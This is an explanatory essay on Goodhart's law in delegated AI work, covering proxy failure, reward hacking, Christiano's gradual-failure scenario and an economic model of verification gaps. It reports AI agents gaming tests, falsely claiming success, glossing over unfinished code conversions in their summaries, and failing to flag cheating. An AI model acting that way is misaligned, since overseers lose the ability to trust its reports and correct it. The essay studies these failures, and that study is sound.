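# Goodhart's law in delegated AI work: how proxy measures and unchecked output let errors build up

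## What is delegated, what is measured and what goes unchecked

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a less reliable guide once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about British monetary policy in the 1970s, and economists, biologists and computer scientists have since applied it to almost any situation in which somebody pursues a goal through a proxy. One such situation is delegated AI work, which a person assigns to an AI system and accepts without redoing. That person has to judge the work by something easier to see, such as whether the tests pass, a reviewer approves or the summary is convincing. Small faults can get past these checks, and it is an open question whether they stay small or build up as AI systems divide the work and pass it along.

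Suppose a bicycle company is deciding whether to sell electric cargo bikes in Portugal. A manager gives the question to three agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a file system. A researcher agent collects sales figures, an analyst agent turns them into a five-year forecast, and a writer agent produces a report with a one-page summary. The manager reads the summary, sees that it is clear and has a source beside every figure, and accepts the report. The manager wanted a sound basis for the decision but checked only a proxy for it, which was whether the summary was readable and had sources.

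Suppose the researcher agent finds that 12,000 cargo bikes were sold last year, with and without motors, but enters the figure in a table under the heading "electric". In the hand-off, the analyst agent receives the table with nothing to mark the figure as doubtful. It correctly computes a forecast from the wrong figure, and the writer agent rounds the result. The manager checks the figure and finds no problem because it has a source. An error that passes every check and enters later work is an escaped error, and this one spreads further if the company orders stock based on the forecast.

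The manager could hardly have checked the aim directly instead of using a proxy, because the report has to be accepted or rejected this week and the company won't learn whether the advice was good for two or three years. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) trace the need for proxies to three limits: many goals are impossible to observe directly, nobody can foresee every consequence, and choosing consistently between options means ranking them on some scale.

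### Goodhart's observation

Charles Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* recounts how the law came about while he was an economist at the Bank of England. His research for the Bank, published in 1970, found a fairly stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank adopted a broad measure of money, which included interest-bearing deposits, as its main gauge of monetary conditions. It also used the finding to argue for ending direct controls on lending, and a new regime followed in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the new regime, under which banks competed for deposits by offering interest rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing what they borrowed.

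A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main one, stayed predictable. Goodhart saw a similar pattern in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, where the relation nearly always broke down worst for whichever measure the central bank preferred. In 1975 he turned this into a joking footnote for a conference in Australia. Its original wording was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when a government puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

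The usual modern wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, on the auditing of British universities. It is catchier than Goodhart's original and also stronger, since he wrote only of a tendency.

John and colleagues prefer the broader term "proxy failure", meaning that the proxy diverges from the goal, often only in part. In one of their cases, Hanoi in 1902, French officials fighting the plague paid one cent for each rat's tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. John and colleagues expect pressure towards proxy failure wherever two conditions hold: rewards or selection depend on the proxy, and there are many ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal. Proxy failure can happen without anyone intending it, but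 it does not always happen. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that they are hard to fake, and an organisation that suffers from its own bad measurements has a reason to fix them. The bicycle company meets both conditions, since there are many ways to write a readable summary of a bad table. It will also suffer if the bikes do not sell, but this restrains the pressure only slowly.

### Four ways for a measure to come apart

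*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from a decision-maker who sees only a proxy *M* for the true goal *G* and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on *M*. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising for *M* weakens its statistical link with *G*. Optimisation pressure is how hard the process searches for high scores. Picking the better of two drafts applies very little pressure, while picking the best of a thousand, or training a model on millions of scored attempts, applies a great deal. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms that weaken the link.

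Regressional Goodhart is the simplest. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, *M* = *G* + *noise*, so anyone who selects for a high score selects partly for lucky noise. Say the manager commissions a hundred reports and a reviewer scores them. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

expected quality above average = score above average × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*noise*)).

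If the reviewer's moods and tastes move the scores as much as quality does, the fraction is one half, so a report that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better. The top-scoring report is still the best choice, but a manager who takes its score at face value will overrate it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, treats it as the easiest of the four to counter, because someone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them. The two views are compatible, because discounting keeps the manager from expecting too much even though the scores stay as noisy as before.

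Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection on a proxy leads to cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did in the ordinary range. Among ordinary summaries, between half a page and three pages long, the shorter ones may well be clearer. But a manager who generates a thousand summaries and keeps the shortest gets two lines with every assumption left out. Summaries of ordinary length give little warning of this. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

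In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy directly, but the change does not improve the goal. For example, a manager notices that good reports tend to be about thirty pages long and orders thirty pages. The good reports were long because their writers had more findings, so requiring the length produces padding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for trained models, in which answer length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. The paper adds that in its experiments this variant would behave much like regressional Goodhart, so the two may be harder to distinguish in data than in theory.

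Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a reviewer agent may reject any figure without a source, while training has rewarded the writer agent for getting past reviewers. The writer agent may then attach a source to every figure, even when the source does not contain that figure. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases like this, where the incentive itself prompts the manipulation, "cobra effects", after a story about a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial effects aside because the models it studied were too weak to produce them. That reason no longer holds. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the aim, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists coding agents that rewrite the tests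 meant to judge them among its standard forms.

The four forms of Goodhart's law often occur together. A model trained against a flawed score may exploit noise in the score, produce outputs outside the familiar range and pad its answers in the same run.

### Errors, selected errors and sabotage

The mislabelled sales figure is a plain error. The agent misread a table, and would have done so whatever the manager later chose to look at. A selected error survives because it looks good. Training, or a manager choosing among drafts, has removed the mistakes that reviewers notice and left those they don't. Sabotage is deliberate, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish it by scheming, where an agent covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They argue that work can go badly wrong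 without scheming, because optimising for approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

In a hypothetical example, an agent's work contains 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, which makes 74 caught and 26 missed. Training against this reviewer then cuts the obvious errors to 10 and leaves the subtle ones unchanged. The reviewer now catches 11 errors and misses 19. Errors caught have fallen by 85% but errors missed by only 27%, so anyone who judges the work by the errors found in review will think it has improved far more than it has. If training also teaches the agent to turn obvious errors into subtle ones, the number missed can rise while the number caught keeps falling.

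The danger is greatest on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A reviewer's approval of such work can be repeatedly wrong in the same direction.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they exercised had not changed. In its closing summary, the agent described the leftover functions as an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

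Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking. He suspects it comes from a mix of habits learned in training and sees no intentional sabotage in it. The evidence is one user's experience, mostly with two models since superseded and mostly on very hard tasks that ran for a long time without supervision. He also thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. Still, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests show similar behaviour in later models. According to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when the coding task was impossible, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. This is reward hacking, and some of it is plainly dishonest, but it does not require a hidden long-term objective.

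This discussion covers plain and selected errors. Sabotage requires different evidence and defences, and errors could build up without it.

### Where models get their proxies

Current models come to delegated work with proxies already built in. After learning to predict text, a model goes through reinforcement learning: it makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wang and colleagues compare three sources for the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and training steers the main model towards answers the reward model rates highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. This squeezes everything people care about in an answer into a single number, and an authoritative tone or neat formatting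 can raise that number by itself. Where an AI grader replaces the people, the score takes on the grader's blind spots and biases. Automatic tests, such as unit tests for code or answer checkers for mathematics, look more objective. But they usually reward the final result and ignore the route, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning can earn as much as a valid derivation. In each case there is a gap,

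Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r*\*(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*),

between *r*\*, the worth of answer *y* to request *x* by the developers' real standard, and *r̃*, the score that training uses.

Greenblatt's guess about the half-finished conversions fits this account. If graders cannot easily tell whether an agent has done the awkward part of a task, training may reward skipping that part and not mentioning it. This account also implies that the manager's check is less independent than it looks. Someone who accepts a report because its summary is confident and well laid out may be applying much the same test that the model learned to pass in training.

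### The claim in four steps

The worry about accumulating error is really a chain of separate claims:

1. The proxy departs from the aim, so some work that scores well is not what the person wanted.
2. The checks miss the departure.
3. Later work builds on it.
4. The total grows, so that the distance between the work and the aim widens from step to step. This growth is drift.

*Embedded Agency* supports the first step by observing that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people ask for and what they want. The Redwood Research post gives an example of the first three steps. Greenblatt had an agent merge several parallel attempts at one task and describe how they differed. One attempt had scored highly by blatantly cheating. The merging agent did not clearly flag this, and Greenblatt spent time having it tune a mixture that included the cheat. The example stops at the third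 step because the agent told him about the cheating as soon as he asked.

An error does not necessarily grow even when the other three steps occur. A wrong sales figure may feed a forecast that nobody uses, or a second mistake may offset it. The analyst agent may compare the figure with bicycle imports and reject it. Much of the disagreement is about how often errors are stopped or offset in these ways.

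One view is that checks do not happen often enough and hidden errors build up by default, as in the AI researcher Paul Christiano's scenario of a society guided by measures that slowly diverge from what people want. Others expect the errors to shrink because models are getting more accurate and the checks, many now run by AI, are improving. A third view is that results depend mainly on organisation. The same models may produce good or bad work depending on how people divide the tasks, who is responsible for the whole and what is rewarded.

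The three views disagree on five questions. Does the gap between measure and aim widen as AI improves, as some formal results on proxy optimisation suggest it can? Do errors grow or fade along a chain of hand-offs? When many agents work in parallel, do their mistakes cancel out, or do they make the same ones? Can checking keep up with the volume of output? And what happens where no later test exposes the error? Unsold bikes will eventually reveal the bicycle company's error, but a laboratory that relies on AI-written safety research to judge its next model may have no such test.

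## The view that hidden errors build up by default

The first part of Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a society guided by failing measures. People get steadily better at reaching the goals they can measure, until they can no longer steer towards the ones they can't. The scenario doesn't require any AI system to have a hidden agenda. In 2026, three business-school researchers built an economic model with a similar structure, in which AI makes work much cheaper to produce but not much cheaper to check. In both accounts, errors build up unless people make a deliberate and successful effort to stop them.

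### Getting what people can measure

Christiano gives the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. The persuader can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to find the best message. These methods suit any goal that gives a quick, measurable result. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants gives no such result, so it can't be done by trial and error. The helper has to understand why a piece of advice would be good for Bob.

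People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because it can try far more strategies than a person can, and extra trials help mainly when their results can be scored. He gives examples of proxies that diverge from the real goal under this pressure, such as persuading someone instead of helping them find out what is true, or reducing reported crime instead of preventing crime. This is the Goodhart effect on the scale of a society, with machine learning as the optimiser.

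The proxies work for a while. Profit is a fair measure of what a company does for its customers until companies find they can earn more by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces raise the public's reported sense of security, but eventually they do it by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors try to use their profits to change the world, but end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

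This could happen on a small scale at the bicycle company. Suppose it keeps the agents whose reports managers approve most often, and managers approve reports that read well. Over several rounds, the reports read better and better, but nothing in the process makes their sales figures more accurate.

### Why people find it hard to correct

The people in Christiano's scenario do notice problems, and at first they improve the proxies and forbid the worst abuses. But the system becomes too complicated for them to repair by reasoning about it, so they hand the repairs to AI as well. Those repairs also depend on trial and error and need a measurable target, so the same problem can recur. If the bicycle company has an agent audit its reports, it may judge the auditor by how many faults it finds. The auditor then learns to find many small ones.

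People also find it hard to be sure that things are going badly. They really do get richer for a time, but looking prosperous is itself one of the targets, so prosperity is poor evidence that all is well. The losses resemble familiar ones, such as corporate lobbying against the public interest, and well-informed people disagree in good faith about whether the new arrangements are worse than the old. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano thinks there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

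He has since added two further obstacles. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by which he meant mostly AI systems, would oppose it. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely risk would arise in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. Someone who doesn't understand a domain may be able to judge work in it only by reading a summary.

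Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want, well enough to avoid catastrophe. The scenario shows what he thought failure would look like if they didn't. He also conceded that the slow decline might be brief, since he expected AI this capable to arrive only shortly before much faster change. The second part of the essay concerns systems that seek influence for themselves, which is closer to sabotage.

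The essay describes a mechanism but contains no data and no estimate of how fast the proxies would diverge from the goals they stand for. Another essay, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about. That objection belongs with the view that errors shrink as models and checks improve.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe an economy in which agents can do most tasks. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Each task in their model has two costs. The cost to automate is the cost of having an agent do the task, and the cost to verify is the cost of having a person establish that the agent did it properly. In words, their formulas are

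cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result shows / expert's experience.

More computing power lowers the first cost but not the second. The "time until the result shows" is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. This takes milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from running, and years for an investment in a new company. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because whoever approved the work remains responsible for any undiscovered errors. Experience reduces this cost because an expert can often predict the result without waiting for it.

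Firms automate a task when an agent costs less than a human wage. They can afford to check the result when verifying it costs less than their verification budget, which is the most they will pay to be sure. Four quantities follow:

- *m*_A is the share of all tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people.
- *m*_H is the share of all tasks that people can afford to verify.
- The measurability gap, Δ*m* = *m*_A − *m*_H, is the difference between the two.
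- The verifiable share, *s*, is the share of tasks that pass both tests.

Suppose that agents can do 70 out of 100 tasks cheaply, people can afford to verify 40, and 35 tasks are on both lists. The gap is 0.30 and the verifiable share is 0.35. These illustrative numbers divide the tasks into the model's four zones as follows, with examples from the bicycle company.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Tasks | Example |
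|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | 35 | Converting a price list into euros |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | 35 | Forecasting sales for five years |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | 5 | Repairing a customer's brakes |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | 25 | Judging whether a dealer will still be a good partner in ten years |

As computing power grows, tasks move from the last two zones into the first two. Once agents can do all 100 tasks, 40 are in the Safe Industrial Zone and 60 are in the Runaway Risk Zone. The gap has doubled to 0.60, even though people can verify as much as before.

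### Why a firm would skip the check

A firm that cannot afford to check a piece of work can still use it. Suppose a proper check of the cargo-bike forecast costs €8,000, and that without it there is a 5% chance of a mistake costing €400,000. The expected loss is €20,000, so the check is worth buying. But if three-quarters of the loss would fall on dealers, suppliers and a bank, the company's own expected loss is only €5,000, and it saves money on average by skipping the check.

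Catalini and colleagues generalise this. In their model, a firm's verification budget rises with the share of the damage it has to pay for, and falls towards the minimum as that share approaches zero. The budget also falls as the firm's agents become more reliable, since each unchecked task then carries less risk. Competition discourages checking too, because if buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, careless sellers undercut careful ones and drive them out of the market. And when one firm invests in checking, the resulting tools and lessons also help its rivals, so every firm has a reason to wait for others to invest first.

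An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Catalini and colleagues call the cost of unchecked, misdirected work a "Trojan Horse" externality because it enters the economy looking like useful output. It passes the automated tests and meets its targets, but fails the purpose for which somebody ordered it. One of their examples is code that passes every functional test and contains a security weakness deep in its components. Another is a tutoring system that raises pupils' satisfaction by giving them the answers. They calculate the size of the externality as

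*X* = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*.

Here *L* is the amount of work agents do, and *s* is now the verified share of that work. Alignment, *τ* (tau), is the degree to which agents do what people intend, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If agents complete 1,000 tasks a week, people verify 600 of them, and alignment is 0.8, then *X* is 0.2 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 80 tasks' worth of harmful output. Suppose the agents' output then doubles, but alignment stays the same and people can still verify only 600 tasks. The verified share falls to 0.3, and *X* rises to 0.2 × 0.7 × 2,000, or 280, which is three and a half times as much harm.

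If this continues, it leads to a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity booms while misdirected work uses up resources that could have gone to consumption or investment. In the model, one more agent wastes more than it contributes when alignment is below a tipping point. That tipping point depends heavily on how much work people verify. If a verified task adds as much as a misdirected one wastes, the tipping point is an alignment level of about 0.57 when people verify 30% of the work, and it disappears once they verify half.

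In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Catalini compares the hidden risk to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that must be fixed later. The consequences may arrive all at once. Catalini and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading algorithms and one large sell order drained the US share market of liquidity within minutes. They also cite the property company Zillow, whose pricing model overvalued houses until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021. These cases show that automated systems can hide losses for a time. They are weaker evidence for a Hollow Economy, because in both cases the problem was discovered and the wider economy kept functioning.

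### The drift equation

Catalini and colleagues treat alignment as something that needs constant upkeep. Their first equation for it, with the subscripts trimmed, is

d*τ*/d*t* = Φ(*T*) + *τ*₀(*A* + *K*) − *η* × Δ*m*.

- d*τ*/d*t* is the rate at which alignment changes over time.
- Φ(*T*) is the improvement that comes from people's work on safety, where *T* is the human time they put into it.
- *τ*₀(*A* + *K*) is the alignment that models inherit from human-made data. *A* is public knowledge and *K* is firms' proprietary knowledge, including experts' ratings of AI output.
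- *η* (eta) is drift sensitivity, or how quickly agents depart from what people intend for a given gap. It is higher for agents that readily game their measures, cope badly with unfamiliar situations or resist correction.
- Δ*m* is the measurability gap.

Oversight holds drift in check as long as the first two terms together are at least as large as the third:

Φ(*T*) + *τ*₀(*A* + *K*) ≥ *η* × Δ*m*.

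Computing power keeps raising the right-hand side. The safety term on the left depends on human time, which people also need for other work.

If the terms stay constant and drift is the stronger, this equation sends alignment straight down through zero, which makes no sense for a quantity between 0 and 1. The paper's formal results use a second version that avoids the problem:

d*τ*/d*t* = (1 − *τ*) × *T* − *τ* × *η* × Δ*m*₊.

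*T* now covers all the human time that goes into steering and checking agents, as a fraction of all human time. Δ*m*₊ equals the gap when the gap is positive and zero otherwise. The first term is repair, which slows as alignment approaches 1 and less remains to fix. The second is drift. When the two are equal, alignment settles at

*τ*\* = *T* / (*T* + *η* × Δ*m*₊).

Catalini and colleagues compare low oversight (*T* = 0.1) with high oversight (*T* = 0.5) in one diagram, where institutions react when the gap reaches 0.40. The table uses those values, adds a smaller and a larger gap, and sets *η* to 1 for simplicity. All the numbers are illustrative.

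| | Gap of 0.20 | Gap of 0.40 | Gap of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oversight (*T* = 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| High oversight (*T* = 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

At a gap of 0.40, increasing oversight fivefold raises alignment from 0.20 to 0.56. If the gap then doubles, alignment falls by more than a quarter. High alignment requires especially large amounts of oversight. Keeping alignment at 0.9 requires *T* to be nine times *η* × Δ*m*, which at a gap of 0.40 is 3.6 times all available human time.

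Under the same formula, alignment settles at a constant level if the gap and the amount of oversight stay fixed, so drift in this model does not cause further drift. Alignment keeps falling only if the gap keeps widening or people cut back their checking. If they stop checking altogether while a gap remains, alignment decays exponentially towards zero.

This drift also differs from the one in the bicycle company's report, where a single wrong figure passed from agent to agent. In the model, *τ* is a single number for a whole economy, and no equation tracks an error from one piece of work to the next. The paper describes hidden flaws accumulating in code and infrastructure, but only in prose. Its mathematics supports the claim that more errors will escape, but gives little information about whether later work enlarges them.

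### Fewer people who can check

So far the supply of checkers has stayed constant. Catalini and colleagues expect it to shrink, for a reason they call the "Missing Junior Loop". People learn to judge work by doing it. A junior analyst who has built fifty sales forecasts has seen most of the ways a sales table can mislead, and that experience is what later makes a good reviewer. If agents take over the junior work, firms save money now and have fewer people able to review the agents in ten years' time. In the simpler form of the model, experience settles at

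experience = (time spent on routine work + time spent on practice) / rate at which experience fades.

Suppose, again for illustration, that people spend 0.6 of their time on routine work and 0.1 on practice, and that experience fades at a rate of 0.1. Experience then settles at 7. If automation cuts routine work to 0.2, experience falls to 3. Because the cost to verify is divided by experience, it rises to about 2.3 times its earlier level. More tasks then exceed the verification budget, the gap widens and alignment falls. Raising practice time from 0.1 to 0.5 would return experience to 7, but someone would have to pay for practice that people used to get from routine work.

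As evidence that this has begun, they cite a 2025 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. It found that the declines were concentrated where AI mostly replaces work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assists it. These employment figures fit the first step of the argument, but it will be years before anyone can see whether having fewer junior workers leads to a shortage of capable reviewers.

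The model's account of wages complicates this step. The calculation above holds experts' pay constant. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues consider the case in which pay rises faster than experience, and there their formula implies that verifying a task costs more with more experienced checkers. A loss of experience would then make checking cheaper. They could reconcile the two cases by letting pay depend on how scarce experts are, but the core model leaves wages fixed.

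The second feedback, the "Codifier's Curse", involves the experts who remain. Each time an expert corrects an agent's contract or rejects its code, the correction becomes training data, which makes the expert a little less necessary for the next model. An expert who foresaw this could refuse the work, but a rival with similar knowledge would take the fee. So the oversight that maintains alignment also helps to widen the gap over time. Catalini and colleagues leave this effect out of their core equations to keep them manageable, so the formula for *τ*\* probably makes oversight look more effective than it is.

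But the same corrections can also lower the cost of checking. The paper separates data used to teach agents what to do, such as finished contracts, from data used to teach people and machines what to reject, such as a lawyer's deletions or an engineer's reasons for blocking a release. An expert's correction can often be used for both. It could widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether it does more to lower the cost of having agents do the work or the cost of checking it, and the paper doesn't estimate either.

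### How far the model can carry the argument

Catalini and colleagues present a theory without estimating its main quantities from data. Nobody has measured *η*, and the results depend on it. With high oversight and a gap of 0.40, alignment is 0.93 if *η* is 0.1, but 0.56 if *η* is 1. The equations show how a Hollow Economy could come about, but a unit of time in them could be a month or a decade, so they can't be used to tell whether such an economy is near.

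In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 447*, Clark (2026) welcomed the paper's ideas but wondered whether parts of it were "theory slop". The economic sections felt AI-generated to him and seemed meant more to look like theory than to support the argument, though he said there was no way to know. The paper's acknowledgements thank four AI models for "scalable execution" and credit the humans with "intent and verification", so the paper may be an example of delegated AI work. This doesn't make the equations wrong, and anyone can check them.

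A more serious difficulty is that the widening gap follows almost directly from the two cost formulas. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but does not appear in the cost to verify, so more of it can only widen the gap. Catalini and colleagues also consider letting AI do the checking, in which case the cost to verify falls with computing power too. But they argue that a checker built like the agent it checks will share its blind spots. They represent this by multiplying *η* by a correlation penalty, *κ* (kappa), which they assume is much greater than 1.

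Much depends on that assumption. Suppose AI checkers cut the gap from 0.40 to 0.10, with *T* at 0.5 and *η* at 1. Alignment then settles at 0.71 if *κ* is 2 and at 0.33 if *κ* is 10, compared with 0.56 without the checkers. The break-even value of *κ* is 4, the factor by which the gap shrank. So AI checking helps whenever it narrows the gap by a larger factor than shared blind spots increase the drift, but the paper includes no measurement of whether it does. Taken literally, the equation also implies that if AI checkers brought every task within budget, the gap and the drift would both fall to zero, whatever the value of *κ*. Catalini and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they warn that such a gap would only appear to have closed.

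The limit on human checking is also partly a matter of definition. In the paper, once a machine can measure something, such as whether code passes a test, checking it counts as execution rather than verification. Verification is therefore the part that only people can do, but it doesn't follow that this part is large or will stay large.

The formula may overstate the cost to verify slow tasks. If wages and experience are equal, it makes work whose result shows after two years 730 times as expensive to verify as work whose result shows after a day. But the bicycle company would not have to wait two years to find its mistake, because anyone who opened the source of the sales figure could see in ten minutes that it included bikes without motors. Inspecting the work can catch many errors long before the result shows, though it helps less with judgements such as whether Portuguese commuters will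 take to cargo bikes at all.

Two of the model's simplifications have opposite effects. The model assumes that unverified work adds nothing to useful output, even when it is correct. But a company that accepts a sound report without checking it still has a sound report, so this assumption makes unchecked delegation look worse than it is. The gap, however, can hide unchecked work because it subtracts the number of tasks people can verify from the number agents can do, whether or not they are the same tasks. If agents can do 40 tasks in 100 and people can verify 50, but only 20 tasks are in both groups, then 20 automated tasks go unchecked even though the gap is negative and the drift term is zero. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative, and use it as a gauge for the case they consider realistic, in which agents can do more tasks than people can verify.

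The strongest part of the argument, that firms save money by skipping checks whose benefits go to others, survives these objections and holds for any value of *η*. The claim that checking cannot keep pace is weaker because it depends on how well AI can check AI.

### What could relax the limit

Catalini and colleagues think the Hollow Economy is avoidable, and each of their remedies changes a particular term in the model. Some tasks need no remedy because checking them naturally takes much less effort than doing them. For example, people can confirm a mathematical proof without retracing how an agent found it.

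For other tasks they want better instruments. In Farsight's 2026 interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini compares these to an aircraft cockpit, which condenses many readings into a few signals that a skilled pilot can act on. Such a tool might have alerted the manager to the mislabelled sales figure. Records of past failures and near misses would also help by showing people and machines what to reject. In the model, these tools and records shorten the time until the result shows, or let an expert check more in an hour.

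Simulated practice could replace the experience that juniors used to gain at work, much as flight simulators train pilots. Catalini expects AI to make such practice quick and cheap, and looks further ahead to brain-computer interfaces that would help people keep up with faster systems. But Catalini and colleagues think simulation can bring people only to the edge of existing knowledge, because an agent can learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly.

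Making firms pay for the damage they cause would raise their verification budgets. In the example of the €8,000 check, a company liable for the full expected loss of €20,000 would pay for the check. Insurance could have a similar effect, but to set a price, insurers need incident reports and records of what agents did. The paper also concedes that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks from very advanced systems.

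The remaining proposals would limit the harm from work that goes unchecked. Developers can design agents to act cautiously when nobody can verify what they are doing, which lowers *η*. Firms can use checkers from a different line of models than the agents they check, which lowers *κ*. They can also cap how much work they give agents according to the share they can verify. With alignment at 0.8 and 60% of the work verified, a firm that would tolerate 40 tasks' worth of harmful output a week could assign 500 tasks. If it verified 80%, it could assign 1,000.

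## The view that errors shrink as models and checks improve

Catalini and colleagues expect errors to build up unless companies and governments make a deliberate effort to stop them. A more optimistic view is that most of this effort will come anyway, because bad work costs money and the tools for catching it keep improving. This view can be right even if proxies are imperfect and today's agents make hidden mistakes, as long as people and AI systems remove faults faster than they add new ones.

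### People replace measures that fail

The critique that questions whether Christiano's scenario is worth worrying about begins with a story about the mathematician George Dantzig. In the late 1940s Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which efficiently finds the best combination of quantities within a set of limits, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. People kept using the algorithm for the many problems that suited it.

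The critique treats this as the usual course of events. People try a new method on everything, notice where it gives absurd answers and stop using it there, and the trials rarely cause large-scale harm. The critique argues that anyone who expects machine learning to be different should explain why. It also found no particular evidence of Christiano's slow decline at the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use. According to the critique, it is also unclear why the gap between what is easy and what is hard to measure should matter more than the technology's other limits, such as its need for huge datasets or its weakness at reasoning about cause and effect.

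These arguments have fair answers. Dantzig could check the menu before he ate anything, but an agent that acts on its own results may carry out a mistake before anyone sees it. In 2019 AI did very little of the economy's work, and one reader thought the scenario applied only once AI did more than 90% of it. If so, a decade without the predicted failures is weak evidence against the scenario. Better models may overcome a shortage of data or a weak grasp of causes, but a model that pursues the wrong measure may just get better at pursuing it.

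In a comment on the essay, Tobias Baumann asked why powerful AI should worsen a problem that human organisations have always had, since a general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI does not necessarily prefer easy measures. He was worried about existing machine learning, which relies on trial and error.

Commercial pressure gives people a reason to act on the failures they notice, because a vendor whose agents produce bad forecasts will lose customers. *Success without dignity* points out that AI companies have several reasons besides fear of catastrophe to invest heavily in making training reward the right behaviour, though it still considers danger likely by default.

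The economist Robin Hanson went further, arguing that Christiano's scenarios don't fit what economists know about agents who fail their employers. Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* quotes Hanson's example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing someone to manage a fortune. Hanson thinks it far from obvious that the child does worse, on average, with a more capable manager.

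Christiano accepts part of this view. Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* argued that powerful narrow AI should improve humanity's ability to steer its own future, and Christiano replied that he did not disagree at all. But AI systems will also be steering the future, and he expects human reasoning to lose out relative to theirs. People may become richer and still have less and less say over the future.

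Customers can only punish failures they can see, which is the main weakness of the argument from incentives. Suppose a wrong total and a mislabelled source do the bicycle company equal damage, but the company traces 90% of wrong totals back to the vendor of its agents and only 5% of mislabelled sources. If each traced error costs the vendor €2,000 in refunds and lost orders, a wrong total costs it €1,800 on average and a mislabelled source €100. The vendor then has eighteen times as much reason to prevent a wrong total as a mislabelled source.

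Repeated correction can also teach a system what people fail to notice. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Christiano's essay, imagined an AI system tasked with reducing crime. It makes the crime report form longer so that fewer people fill it in, but people quickly notice and stop it. Hobson thought they would have to patch the system many times before it found a trick they didn't notice. He expected early failures to make people cautious and the remaining harm to be fairly minor.

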